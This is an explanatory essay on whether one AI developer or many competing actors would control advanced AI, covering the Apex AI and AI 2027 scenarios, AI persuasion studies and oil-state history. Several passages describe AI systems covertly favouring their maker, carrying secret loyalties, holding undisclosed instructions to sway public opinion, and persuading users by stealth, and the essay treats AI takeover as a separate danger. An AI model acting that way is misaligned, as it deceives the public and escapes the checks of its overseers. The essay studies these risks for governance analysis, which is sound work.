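# One controlling AI developer or many competing actors: stability and human power

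## The claim and the opposing view

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people who follow the field expect such systems to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and some expect this within a decade. Whoever directs a superintelligent system could run millions of copies of it, and groups of these copies could each do the work of a whole ministry or research institute. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask whether one actor or many will control this technology, and they disagree about which would be worse for everyone else.

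A single controller is one company, government, small group or AI system that no other actor can overrule. In a many-actor world, multiple independent actors hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. Writers on the subject also call these outcomes "unipolar" and "multipolar", and often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for the first. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The present world is a long way from that. No country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation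 80,000 Hours.

### One controller and a comfortable public

The claim is roughly that one AI developer will pull ahead of all the others and end up in control. It will keep people content, which it will easily have the resources to do. They will live well but have no say in anything important, and the arrangement will last because nobody can challenge the developer. Any of these four predictions could be wrong even if the others are right.

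Control comes first. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The first project to automate this research could turn a modest lead into a decisive advantage, one large enough to let its holder defeat or shut out all rivals. 80,000 Hours concedes that the explosion might fizzle, or that laggards might catch up. The size of the starting lead matters too. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had one dominant American company. By the start of 2026 several companies were jockeying for the lead, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gave the front-runner two rivals only a month behind. A month settles nothing unless a month of progress is worth an enormous amount, so this part of the claim leans heavily on how fast the explosion goes. (There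 are slower routes. A developer might grow so rich that governments bend to it, or help a faction to seize a state.)

The next prediction is placation, which means keeping people content through income, services, entertainment or persuasion so that they do not contest their lack of power. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described an America that still holds elections, in which nobody has a job and the candidate with the "nicest material sops" wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This is probably the shakiest of the four predictions. A controller needs to placate people only while they can still cause trouble. Once they can't, their comfort depends on generosity, and the profile's case for material abundance holds only "if the powerful chose to allow it". Hadshar also takes mass starvation seriously, because rich countries already let people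 in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them little. However, a ruler who cannot lose power also has less reason to jail or torture dissidents, and it is hard to say in advance whether that effect would be larger than the loss of a motive to provide for people.

Disempowerment means that most people lose any effective say over the decisions that shape their lives, whatever their living standard. The argument for expecting it is that those in power would no longer need other people's labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone working on that scale has to win the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems do the work instead, a strike stops nothing, and if they also do the policing and the fighting, an uprising has little chance of succeeding. But voters, courts and the press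 hold power today, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Much then depends on whether they can still find out what is going on if people get their news and advice from AI systems that the controlling developer built.

The last prediction concerns stability, or how well an arrangement of power lasts through shocks, challengers and changes of leader. The extreme case is lock-in, where later generations cannot change the arrangement. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list several weak points that dictatorships have reliably had so far: the ruler depends on generals and officials who could stage a coup, rival states apply pressure, and the ruler eventually dies. Loyal AI could replace the generals and officials, a self-reinforcing lead could hold off the rivals, and AI systems could keep applying the ruler's values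 after the ruler's death.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power as an actor acquiring power through AI, using it to disempower the majority, and entrenching the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. A regime that rules by surveillance and fear fits this definition just as well as one that gives people a generous income, so evidence for concentrated power does not show that people would be content under it.

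### Many actors and no settled order

People who fear competition more worry instead that many actors will obtain advanced AI and then fight, race or keep overthrowing each other, so that no lasting order forms.

Whether many actors obtain advanced AI depends on how well developers and governments can keep it from spreading. Several companies might reach the same level of capability within weeks of each other. Spies might steal a model. A company might publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once it has been released.

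Seth Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains why the holders might fight by treating their situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. Repeated rounds often make cooperation possible in such games because players can punish a cheat in the next round, but a single round removes that option. In Herd's version, the first to attack probably wins, by hiding while its AI improves itself and its weapons exponentially. This assumes a particular offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend in a given field. Where defence is easy, a surprise attack gains little, so the players have less reason to attack.

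Competition can also do damage without a war, because developers in a race have reason to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours worries about concentrated power, but grants that a sole developer would not face that pressure and that a single dominant country would end the risk of war between great powers. *The polarity problem*, a draft on how the two outcomes differ, adds that long wars between AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many of those systems were on humanity's side. But the draft also suggests that if there were several superintelligent systems, people might survive even if only some of the systems were friendly, and might keep influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

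The prediction that no lasting order forms is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma argument. If the first to attack probably wins, the fighting would probably end with a single controller. Herd made a similar point in a note added later to the essay, saying that the first groups to control such AI would probably act to stop its spread before everyone had it, even at some risk. On this reading, the many-actor world is unstable because it tends to collapse into control by one actor. Disorder would continue indefinitely only if new weapons kept appearing faster than any victor could consolidate power. Alternatively, the actors might get used to each other. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes "Decentralised mayhem", in which a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, uncensored versions circulate online,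 and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks. The scenario ends in a wary equilibrium, with better defences and very little trust.

### A company, a government or the AI itself

Control by "one developer" could mean rule by a company's leaders, by a government that has taken over the company or built its own system, or by the AI itself. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A state can regulate a company or confiscate its property. A head of state already commands the army but, at least in a democracy, faces courts and elections. None of these constraints would bind an AI system acting for itself.

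Most of the argument about company leaders and governments assumes obedient AI, which reliably does what its controller intends, whatever that is. Technical writers often call it "intent-aligned". This is a large assumption. If the systems are not obedient, the executives or generals who believe they are in control may not be, and the question becomes what goals the AI has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls it as separate dangers. Doubt about obedience may even protect the public a little, since a would-be ruler has to consider that the AI might turn on them. Making AI obedient would remove that worry, and obedience by itself protects only the person giving the orders.

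### Bostrom on singletons and unchecked evolution

Both sides of the dispute draw heavily on Bostrom, who leaned towards a singleton. In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked what happens when minds can copy and redesign themselves and nobody limits the competition among them. People value humour, art, play and love, which may once have helped their ancestors survive and find mates, but nothing guarantees that these will stay useful. Minds that drop them and work all the time could multiply faster. In a stranger variant, minds hand over one function after another to efficient standard modules, until a rich and complicated economy runs with nobody conscious in it. All this could happen without war or crime. A community that refuses to join in keeps what it values but shrinks to a negligible share of the whole. Bostrom therefore concluded that under some conditions only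 global coordination could help, by changing which kinds of mind prosper.

*What is a Singleton?* includes that argument in a list of problems that a singleton could solve, along with arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. The list also includes a lone state or elite that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest of humanity. Such an elite might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom's answer was that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Arguments over whether "a singleton" would be good often go wrong because the word covers both the danger and one proposed remedy. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. The shared moral code is looser than a single controller in the sense used here,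 because no one is in charge of it.

In the note, Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly governed country today loses people to emigration, falls behind its neighbours and can copy what works elsewhere. People under a bad singleton would have nowhere to emigrate, and it would have no rivals to fall behind or copy. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that with good enough surveillance and mind control it might be "perpetually stable".

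Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses in part of a chapter what would happen if no singleton formed. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* summarises the analysis, which assumes that cheap machine substitutes for human workers are introduced rapidly, with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the cost of running the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live on. Owners of capital, which includes AI, collect all the income, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If new minds also draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the pool runs short. The guide also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's opposing view that machines will always complement some people, who will grow extremely wealthy and pay others fairly well to work roughly as personal servants. It cautions against reading much into how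 briefly the book covers these outcomes, since the economist Robin Hanson, among others, thinks they are more likely than a singleton.

### Stability and human power as separate questions

The number of actors in control does not determine how much power people have, and neither of these determines how long an arrangement will last. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could be equally stable, and many competing firms could leave people with a great deal of power or with none.

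| | People keep an effective say | People have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller | A democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's singletons: nobody outside can overrule it, but its citizens can vote its leaders out | The Apex AI story from 80,000 Hours: executives steer every major decision while the public sees little to worry about |
| Many-actor world | "A bright winter", from CFG: progress slows, and cheap open-source AI becomes an everyday tool for most people | The competitive economy in *Superintelligence 17*: rival owners take all the income and other people live on charity or redistribution |

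Each of these situations could be durable or fragile. The original claim is a prediction that the one in the top right would last, and the opposing view is that everything in the bottom row is unstable. Somebody could accept both. The two sides often fail to address each other's point here, because stability is an advantage only to someone who already likes the situation that would last. Another view is that competition itself can take away people's power without any ruler being to blame, which would mean that most of the danger is in the bottom right.

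### Nine cases

Nine cases bear on these predictions. The Apex AI story is fiction, and can be used to check whether placation and disempowerment fit together in a believable sequence of events. The oil monarchies are historical examples of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing their people's work. They show whether a government that can do without its people's labour still provides for them, and whether such rule lasts. A 2026 debate over one secure ruler or many rivals covers what a controller with obedient AI would choose to do with everyone else.

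A formal model of whether one developer can gain control relates the length of the leader's lead to the difficulty of attack and defence. The 2026 dispute between the US government and the AI developer Anthropic is a test of whether a company could gain control while still subject to a state. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows what one country did with a weapon no rival had, and is relevant to recent proposals to deter anyone from building an AI monopoly.

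The October 2026 emergency over security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, tests whether defenders can keep up in a many-actor world, where capable AI is in many hands. Simulated societies of AI agents, such as Emergence World, test whether many such agents settle into a social order or destroy the one they have. Many opponents of a single controller assume, without saying so, that people keep their power as long as nobody monopolises AI. The argument about gradual disempowerment tests that assumption.

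## The Apex AI scenario of a content but powerless public

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours includes a short fictional scenario in which the executives of an American company, Apex AI, come to steer the world without visibly seizing power. Hadshar calls the story very stylised, and fiction can't show that an outcome is likely. But writing a story requires specifying who does what and when, which makes gaps in the argument easier to spot.

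### 2029, 2032 and 2035

In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and an intelligence explosion begins. Competitors, including some in China, start their own explosions within months. The US government then fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the US, so it places all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of government officials and lab executives. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers, which matters more than the seats.

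By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, infrastructure and income redistribution. Only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the best tools. The president then proposes to block Apex's merger with another company, Paradox AI. The merger would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models from the council's AI systems predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those systems run on Apex technology and favor Apex's interests, too subtly for weaker models to detect. Citizens' own AI advisers are usually lesser Apex or Paradox models, and when asked about the merger, they argue persuasively that it serves the nation.

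By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size while other countries have stagnated. AI systems controlled by the Apex and Paradox executives draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. News and social media pass through the same companies' systems and give the impression that there is little to worry about. The executives could openly take over the council but don't need to, because they already get the outcome they want on every major decision.

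A government that wants to beat China brings the industry together, and so creates the position that the executives later occupy. Apex's technical lead matters less than one might expect, since its rivals are only months behind in 2029 and would presumably still be competing in 2032 without the council.

The story also contains surprisingly little placation. The council decides how to redistribute income, but Hadshar doesn't say how. People stay calm mainly because they want to beat China and because everything they read is reassuring. Money plays a larger role in the scenario Hadshar describes in an 80,000 Hours interview, where elections go to whoever offers the best benefits. Zershaaneh Qureshi, the interviewer, found it hard to believe that groups who had campaigned for decades to win the vote would let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed, and doesn't expect that to happen in the United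 States. Instead, small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so everyone on the ballot already approves of what those companies are doing. Voters put up with this because they are getting richer, and the few people who make the important decisions also influence what voters believe, such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

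Voters in this version still have some power, since they can vote for whoever offers them more. They could presumably also vote for a candidate who promised to tax the AI companies heavily or put them under the control of Congress. The account works only if such candidates never reach the ballot, so it depends heavily on how the parties choose them. It isn't obvious that a handful of companies could block these candidates in both parties and every state while some of the press was still free.

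### How people would lose their leverage

Both versions rely on the same four changes, any of which might not happen: labour loses its value, governments come to depend on revenue from AI companies, AI replaces soldiers and officials, and the controller's systems filter the information people receive.

80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human work. If AI and robots did nearly everything better and more cheaply, much of that money would go to whoever owned them. This requires AI to take over physical and personal work as well as office work. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could become the bottleneck for the whole economy, and wages for them could rise sharply. Hadshar thinks that manual workers may gain leverage for a while after office workers lose theirs, and that people could use that time to strengthen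 their institutions. Losing a wage also doesn't have to mean losing political influence, since pensioners and the unemployed vote today. Hadshar replies that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to want them healthy, educated and employed. If the taxes come from AI companies instead, it has more reason to look after the companies. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse in oil states. But a government that depends on a company for revenue can also raise the company's taxes or nationalise it. To prevail over the government, the company needs a way to prevent this, such as threatening to move abroad or, in the Apex story, controlling the advice the government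 acts on. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the new wealth by default, though people who can't strike have little power to insist on it.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI is probably the most important change, because it removes people who could refuse orders. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and an official can stall or talk to a journalist. 80,000 Hours describes several ways the AI systems that replace them could end up serving one person. The armed forces might train their systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. A company might build in a secret loyalty that each generation of AI passes on to the next, or somebody might hack the military's systems. The automation wouldn't need to be complete for a coup. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But running a country takes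 far more people than a coup, so AI may matter more for keeping power than for taking it.

None of this works if the AI can also refuse orders. Developers could train government systems to follow the law whoever gives the orders, and auditors could search them for hidden loyalties. Military procurement is also very slow, which should leave time for checks. Hadshar worries about this slowness, because an institution that moves slowly for years and then rushes under pressure may have no habit of careful vetting. If one supplier were far ahead, only its own systems might be capable enough to inspect its products. Some safeguards also reduce one danger while increasing another. An audit that stops a company from building in secret loyalties also stops it from using them to disable systems that an abusive government has turned on its people.

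Qureshi doubted that people would trust AI for information so readily, since the average ChatGPT user probably doesn't expect impartial answers about its developer, OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but didn't. If events move fast enough, nobody will be able to keep up without AI to filter the news. Crude bias might protect people by putting them off AI altogether, so the danger is bias mild enough that people keep using AI. Hadshar also thinks that journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks than the public as a whole, so whose AI they use is a pressing question.

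One decent independent adviser could spoil Apex's scheme. Even if a weaker model failed to detect the bias in Apex's systems, as the scenario requires, it could still advise its user that nobody should own 60% of the country's AI computing power.

The timing of the four changes also matters, because placating the public has no purpose once people can no longer cause trouble. Today a government that cancelled an election would face severe consequences. If the army and economy were automated, Hadshar says, people might be upset, "but why would that matter?" Placation may therefore have to work for only a few years, but during those years newspapers, courts and rival companies could still interfere with it.

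### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar society that comes about differently. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, the leading American company, OpenBrain, takes the time to make its AI obedient and absorbs its American competitors. An Oversight Committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, takes charge of the AI. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's governing rules. Every member can also read the logs of how the others use the most powerful models, so that nobody can get superintelligent help in plotting against the rest.

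At first, people are losing their jobs and mostly want AI development to stop. In May 2028 they get access to a superhuman model. *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that this model has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, and a treaty with China removes the threat of war. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and the public is "mostly mollified". The Vice President wins the election, which is mostly fair because the committee gives both campaigns the same help from AI.

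By 2029 some people do makeshift government jobs and others collect a generous basic income. Poverty is disappearing even in developing countries. Everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system but mostly limits it to real crime, and the AI is skilled enough at public relations to calm much of the remaining dissent. Even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs.

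People in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* have better reasons to be content than the public in the Apex story. They have escaped a war and get new medicines every week, so the propaganda can cite real benefits. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the long-run outcome to be very positive for most people compared with their expectations in 2025. Yet Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Both descriptions of the slowdown ending can be right, because people can be much better off and still have no say.

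Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement can last, because a committee that holds all the hard power but mostly leaves elections alone will eventually face demands to hand that power over. The committee can then give way, or it can use the AI to subvert democracy, which would probably let it keep power indefinitely. They consider both outcomes plausible. Congress has a chance if the committee is divided, because the AIs won't all serve one side and members who favour democracy can go to the press. The Apex executives don't face this problem, since they agree with each other and control what the rest of the council sees. If this is right, the public's mood matters less than whether the people at the top stay united.

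The slowdown ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. The team has since published its preferred course, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team argues that a slower pace would reduce mass job loss and the concentration of power in countries and companies.

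### Experiments on AI persuasion

In all of these accounts, AI helps keep people calm by talking to them. Two large studies from 2026 measured how well AI can change people's minds, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues,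 did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching, some of it against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The advantage seems to come from how much the AI says. When the researchers limited it to one message of about 50 words roughly every 90 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were largely unable to tell. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

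Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These participants were sitting through a paid conversation about politics, with a median length of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion has to fit into ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal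 basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. (Basic income is also the main tool of placation in *AI 2027*. The researchers chose it partly because few Americans have firm views on it.)

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
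|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single percentage point is too small to distinguish from no effect. One reason for the weak result is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. But even for people who did receive the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. People in the group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the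 study.

AI can be very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss a subject with it, but much less so when it works the subject into conversations about other things. The Apex story mostly involves the more persuasive kind of conversation, because citizens ask their advisers about the merger themselves. Few people seem to ask AI about such matters now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A population that relied on AI for nearly all its news would presumably ask more often.

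A single controller would also not face some of the experiment's limits. Users who find a chatbot biased can switch to another one today, but not if one company runs them all. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately kept those restrained. A company could train its model to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources. But their participants held weak views on a minor issue, and opinions on something people care about should be harder to shift. Because the effects fade, a controller would have to keep up the effort for years, and outside auditors could detect it by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

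Neither team measured contentment. Changing someone's view of a policy falls far short of getting them to accept a life without work or influence, and a controller who wanted that would probably have to provide a good income as well as use persuasion. The experiments also don't cover the kind of influence that matters most in the Apex story, where slanted economic models change the decisions of a president and a nine-member council. A few officials who depend on one company's analysis every day are much easier to influence than millions of voters who seldom mention politics.

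### Reasons to expect power to stay distributed

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning but far from certain. Besides a weak intelligence explosion, the profile gives several reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI's most important abilities, such as persuasion, might have a low ceiling. Progress might also come to depend less on expensive training runs and more on the computing power a model uses while it works, which could let more companies reach the frontier. If those companies kept competing for customers, ordinary people would have very capable AI of their own, and might use it to make government more transparent or take part in it more directly. Existing regulators might be good enough at sharing the gains and preventing misuse. The people who end up in charge might even want to do good, though Hadshar doesn't find that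 argument very compelling.

A slower pace would rule out the version of this scenario in which one company races ahead of everyone else, but other versions would still be possible. A head of state could buy AI from several equally matched companies and make all of it personally loyal. The companies' executives could also end up governing together as a committee.

The simplest objection, which Qureshi pressed hard, is that almost nobody wants this to happen. Most of today's politicians, billionaires and AI executives would lose their power along with everyone else, and they have the means to resist. Hadshar replied that powerful people often fail to act on their own long-term interests, and that a war, mass unemployment or a fight over AI rights could easily take up all their attention. It may also be hard to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power from the outside. If AI brings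 enormous returns to capital, anyone who already owns some will become very rich, and Hadshar worries that such people will take the money rather than resist, even if it leaves their children without political rights.

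## Oil states that do not need their people's labour

In the Apex story, a government comes to live on the income of a few AI companies and stops depending on its citizens' work. Real governments that live on oil income are in a similar position, because an oil field needs few workers and most of what it earns can go straight to the state. These rentier states are the nearest thing to a real test of whether a government can provide for people, deny them a say and keep them quiet for decades.

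### Why oil money might keep people quiet

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects Middle East specialists' explanations of how oil could hinder democracy. A government with enough oil income can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may care less about how the government spends its money. This idea comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax had to concede some representation. Oil money also pays for public jobs and subsidies, which weaken the demand for change. A rich state can also crowd out or buy up the independent businesses and associations that might otherwise press for rights.

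Ross calls all of this the "rentier effect" and distinguishes it from a "repression effect", in which people want democracy as much as anyone else but the government can afford more soldiers and police. Only the rentier effect placates people, so a finding that oil keeps autocrats in power doesn't show that their subjects are content.

Some specialists doubt the argument about tax. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East often caused revolts but rarely led people to demand democracy.

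### Testing the link between oil and autocracy

Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). The model predicts a country's score from its circumstances five years earlier:

Regime(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Regime(t−5) + year effects

Oil and Minerals are the country's exports of each as a percentage of national income, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD shows whether the country belongs to that group of mostly rich industrial countries. Because the equation includes the country's own earlier score, the other terms account for the change since then. Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035, so a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. The loss was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million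 people, a new field earning $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross had less success in showing why this happens. Adding a measure of taxation to the model shrank the oil effect by only 17%, when the effect should have disappeared if low taxes explained all of it. A measure of government spending reduced it by 7%, and one of military spending by 6%. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

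Ross also reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history, which might have made some of them both undemocratic and dependent on oil.

Haber and Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that resources might have harmed democracy in eight and helped it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

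Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil states. Haber and Menaldo had inferred that oil did no harm because oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy in the same period.

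The reply's finding holds up with fixed effects, which answers the main objection to the earlier work, but the size of the effect is less certain. A large increase in oil income (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point on a 100-point scale if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the affected countries after 1984.

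Oil's effect on a country's politics depended on who received the money, and it was small while foreign companies took the profits. Likewise, a government that hosts a rich AI company but hardly taxes it isn't a rentier state in this sense. The company's executives, not the government, would be able to do without the public.

Waldner and Smith raise a different difficulty in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. Oil affected which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became sovereign countries. A dataset of existing countries leaves out the territories that did not, so it can make oil look like the cause of a regime's survival. Once Waldner and Smith correct for this, oil's effect on autocratic survival is negligible. This makes it harder to generalise from the Gulf monarchies, the best-known examples of rich, quiet autocracies.

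### Protection from rivals and from the public

Oil may protect dictators mainly from being replaced by other dictators. Frantz, Geddes and Wright report in *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (Good Authority, 2014) that when a country's oil income rises, a new dictatorship becomes less likely to replace the old one, while the chance of a transition to democracy hardly changes. They think the money buys the army's support. Their finding on democracy is hard to reconcile with Andersen and Ross's, but under either result the regime lasts longer.

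Oil income is a slippery thing to measure, since a ruler decides how much to pump. Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, used the discovery of giant oil and gas fields instead, because nobody can choose when to find one. In their model the ruler and the opposition both spend money on arms, and the opposition also chooses when to attack. A discovery makes the country a more valuable prize, but it also gives the ruler more to spend on defence. A small discovery can therefore make the ruler more likely to fall, while a large one makes it less likely. In data on more than 500 autocrats since 1868, a giant discovery cut the risk of overthrow by 30–50% and more than doubled the time a ruler had left. It worked mostly by delaying coups and did less to make them fail. (Most coups fail anyway: 63% in this data.)

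Brausmann and Grieg also consider a ruler who shares more of the income. Sharing can buy off opponents, but it can also give them the means to organise. Placation carries the same risk as long as the public can still use the money to organise.

Countries whose oil began to run out provide better evidence that payments keep the public quiet. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries for ten years before and twenty years after their production peaked. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the general trend. The scores began to rise relative to the trend almost immediately afterwards, and were about 9 percentage points above it after 15 years. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of national income within ten years of the peak. Protests for democracy increased, but state violence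 did not increase for most of that decade.

Andersen and colleagues can't rule out another cause that arose around the same time in many of these countries, though the timing makes this less likely. If they are right, people still wanted power after decades of dependence, and asked for more of it once the government had less to give them. In an AI economy, the government might never have less to give, since AI doesn't run out as an oil field does.

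### The Gulf monarchies in 2011

In early 2011, protests drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf monarchies increased public spending. Saudi Arabia announced a $36 billion package for its own people, which Washington Institute's *Gulf States Mull Massive Aid to Oman and Bahrain* read as a sign that the region's rulers were unwilling to make political concessions. By June the Saudi total had reached $130 billion. According to MEED's *Saudi Arabia steps up spending* (2011), the government also strongly warned that it would not tolerate protests. Global Finance's *Regional Report* noted that Kuwait gave every citizen $3,500 and promised a year of free food, officially to celebrate an anniversary. Oman raised the minimum wage of its 150,000 public employees from $364 to $520 a month, according to bpb's *Arab Spring and Labor Markets*. The business news service Zawya (2012)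 put the Gulf governments' promises of extra spending at $157 billion, about 13.4% of the region's income for 2011.

All six Gulf monarchies survived the 2011 Arab uprisings, but Bahrain's came close to falling. *Resilient Royals* (Yom and Gause, 2012) estimates that well over 100,000 Bahrainis marched at the height of the protests, out of fewer than 570,000 citizens. The king might have calmed the protesters by appointing a new cabinet, but relatives who ran the government and the army refused. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours then sent about 1,500 soldiers and police, and the monarchy crushed the uprising. The neighbours also promised money, and Bahrain and Oman reportedly received $20 billion between them that March, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

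Yom and Gause attribute the monarchies' survival to broad coalitions of supporters as well as money and foreign patrons. Saudi Arabia's royal family had long-standing alliances with the religious establishment and big business. Kuwait's royal family had given merchants, tribes and the Shia minority a political voice after nearly losing power in 1938. These groups supported the ruler because they expected to lose from a revolution. So even in the quietest Gulf states, people other than the ruler mattered, and some groups had gained from bargaining.

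Libya had plenty of oil too. Muammar Qaddafi took power from a king in 1969 and used oil revenue to pay for the usual jobs and subsidies. Oil may have helped him rule for 42 years, but it didn't prevent his overthrow in 2011. Parts of the army and many officials deserted, rebels took several cities, and NATO aircraft attacked the forces that remained loyal. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October.

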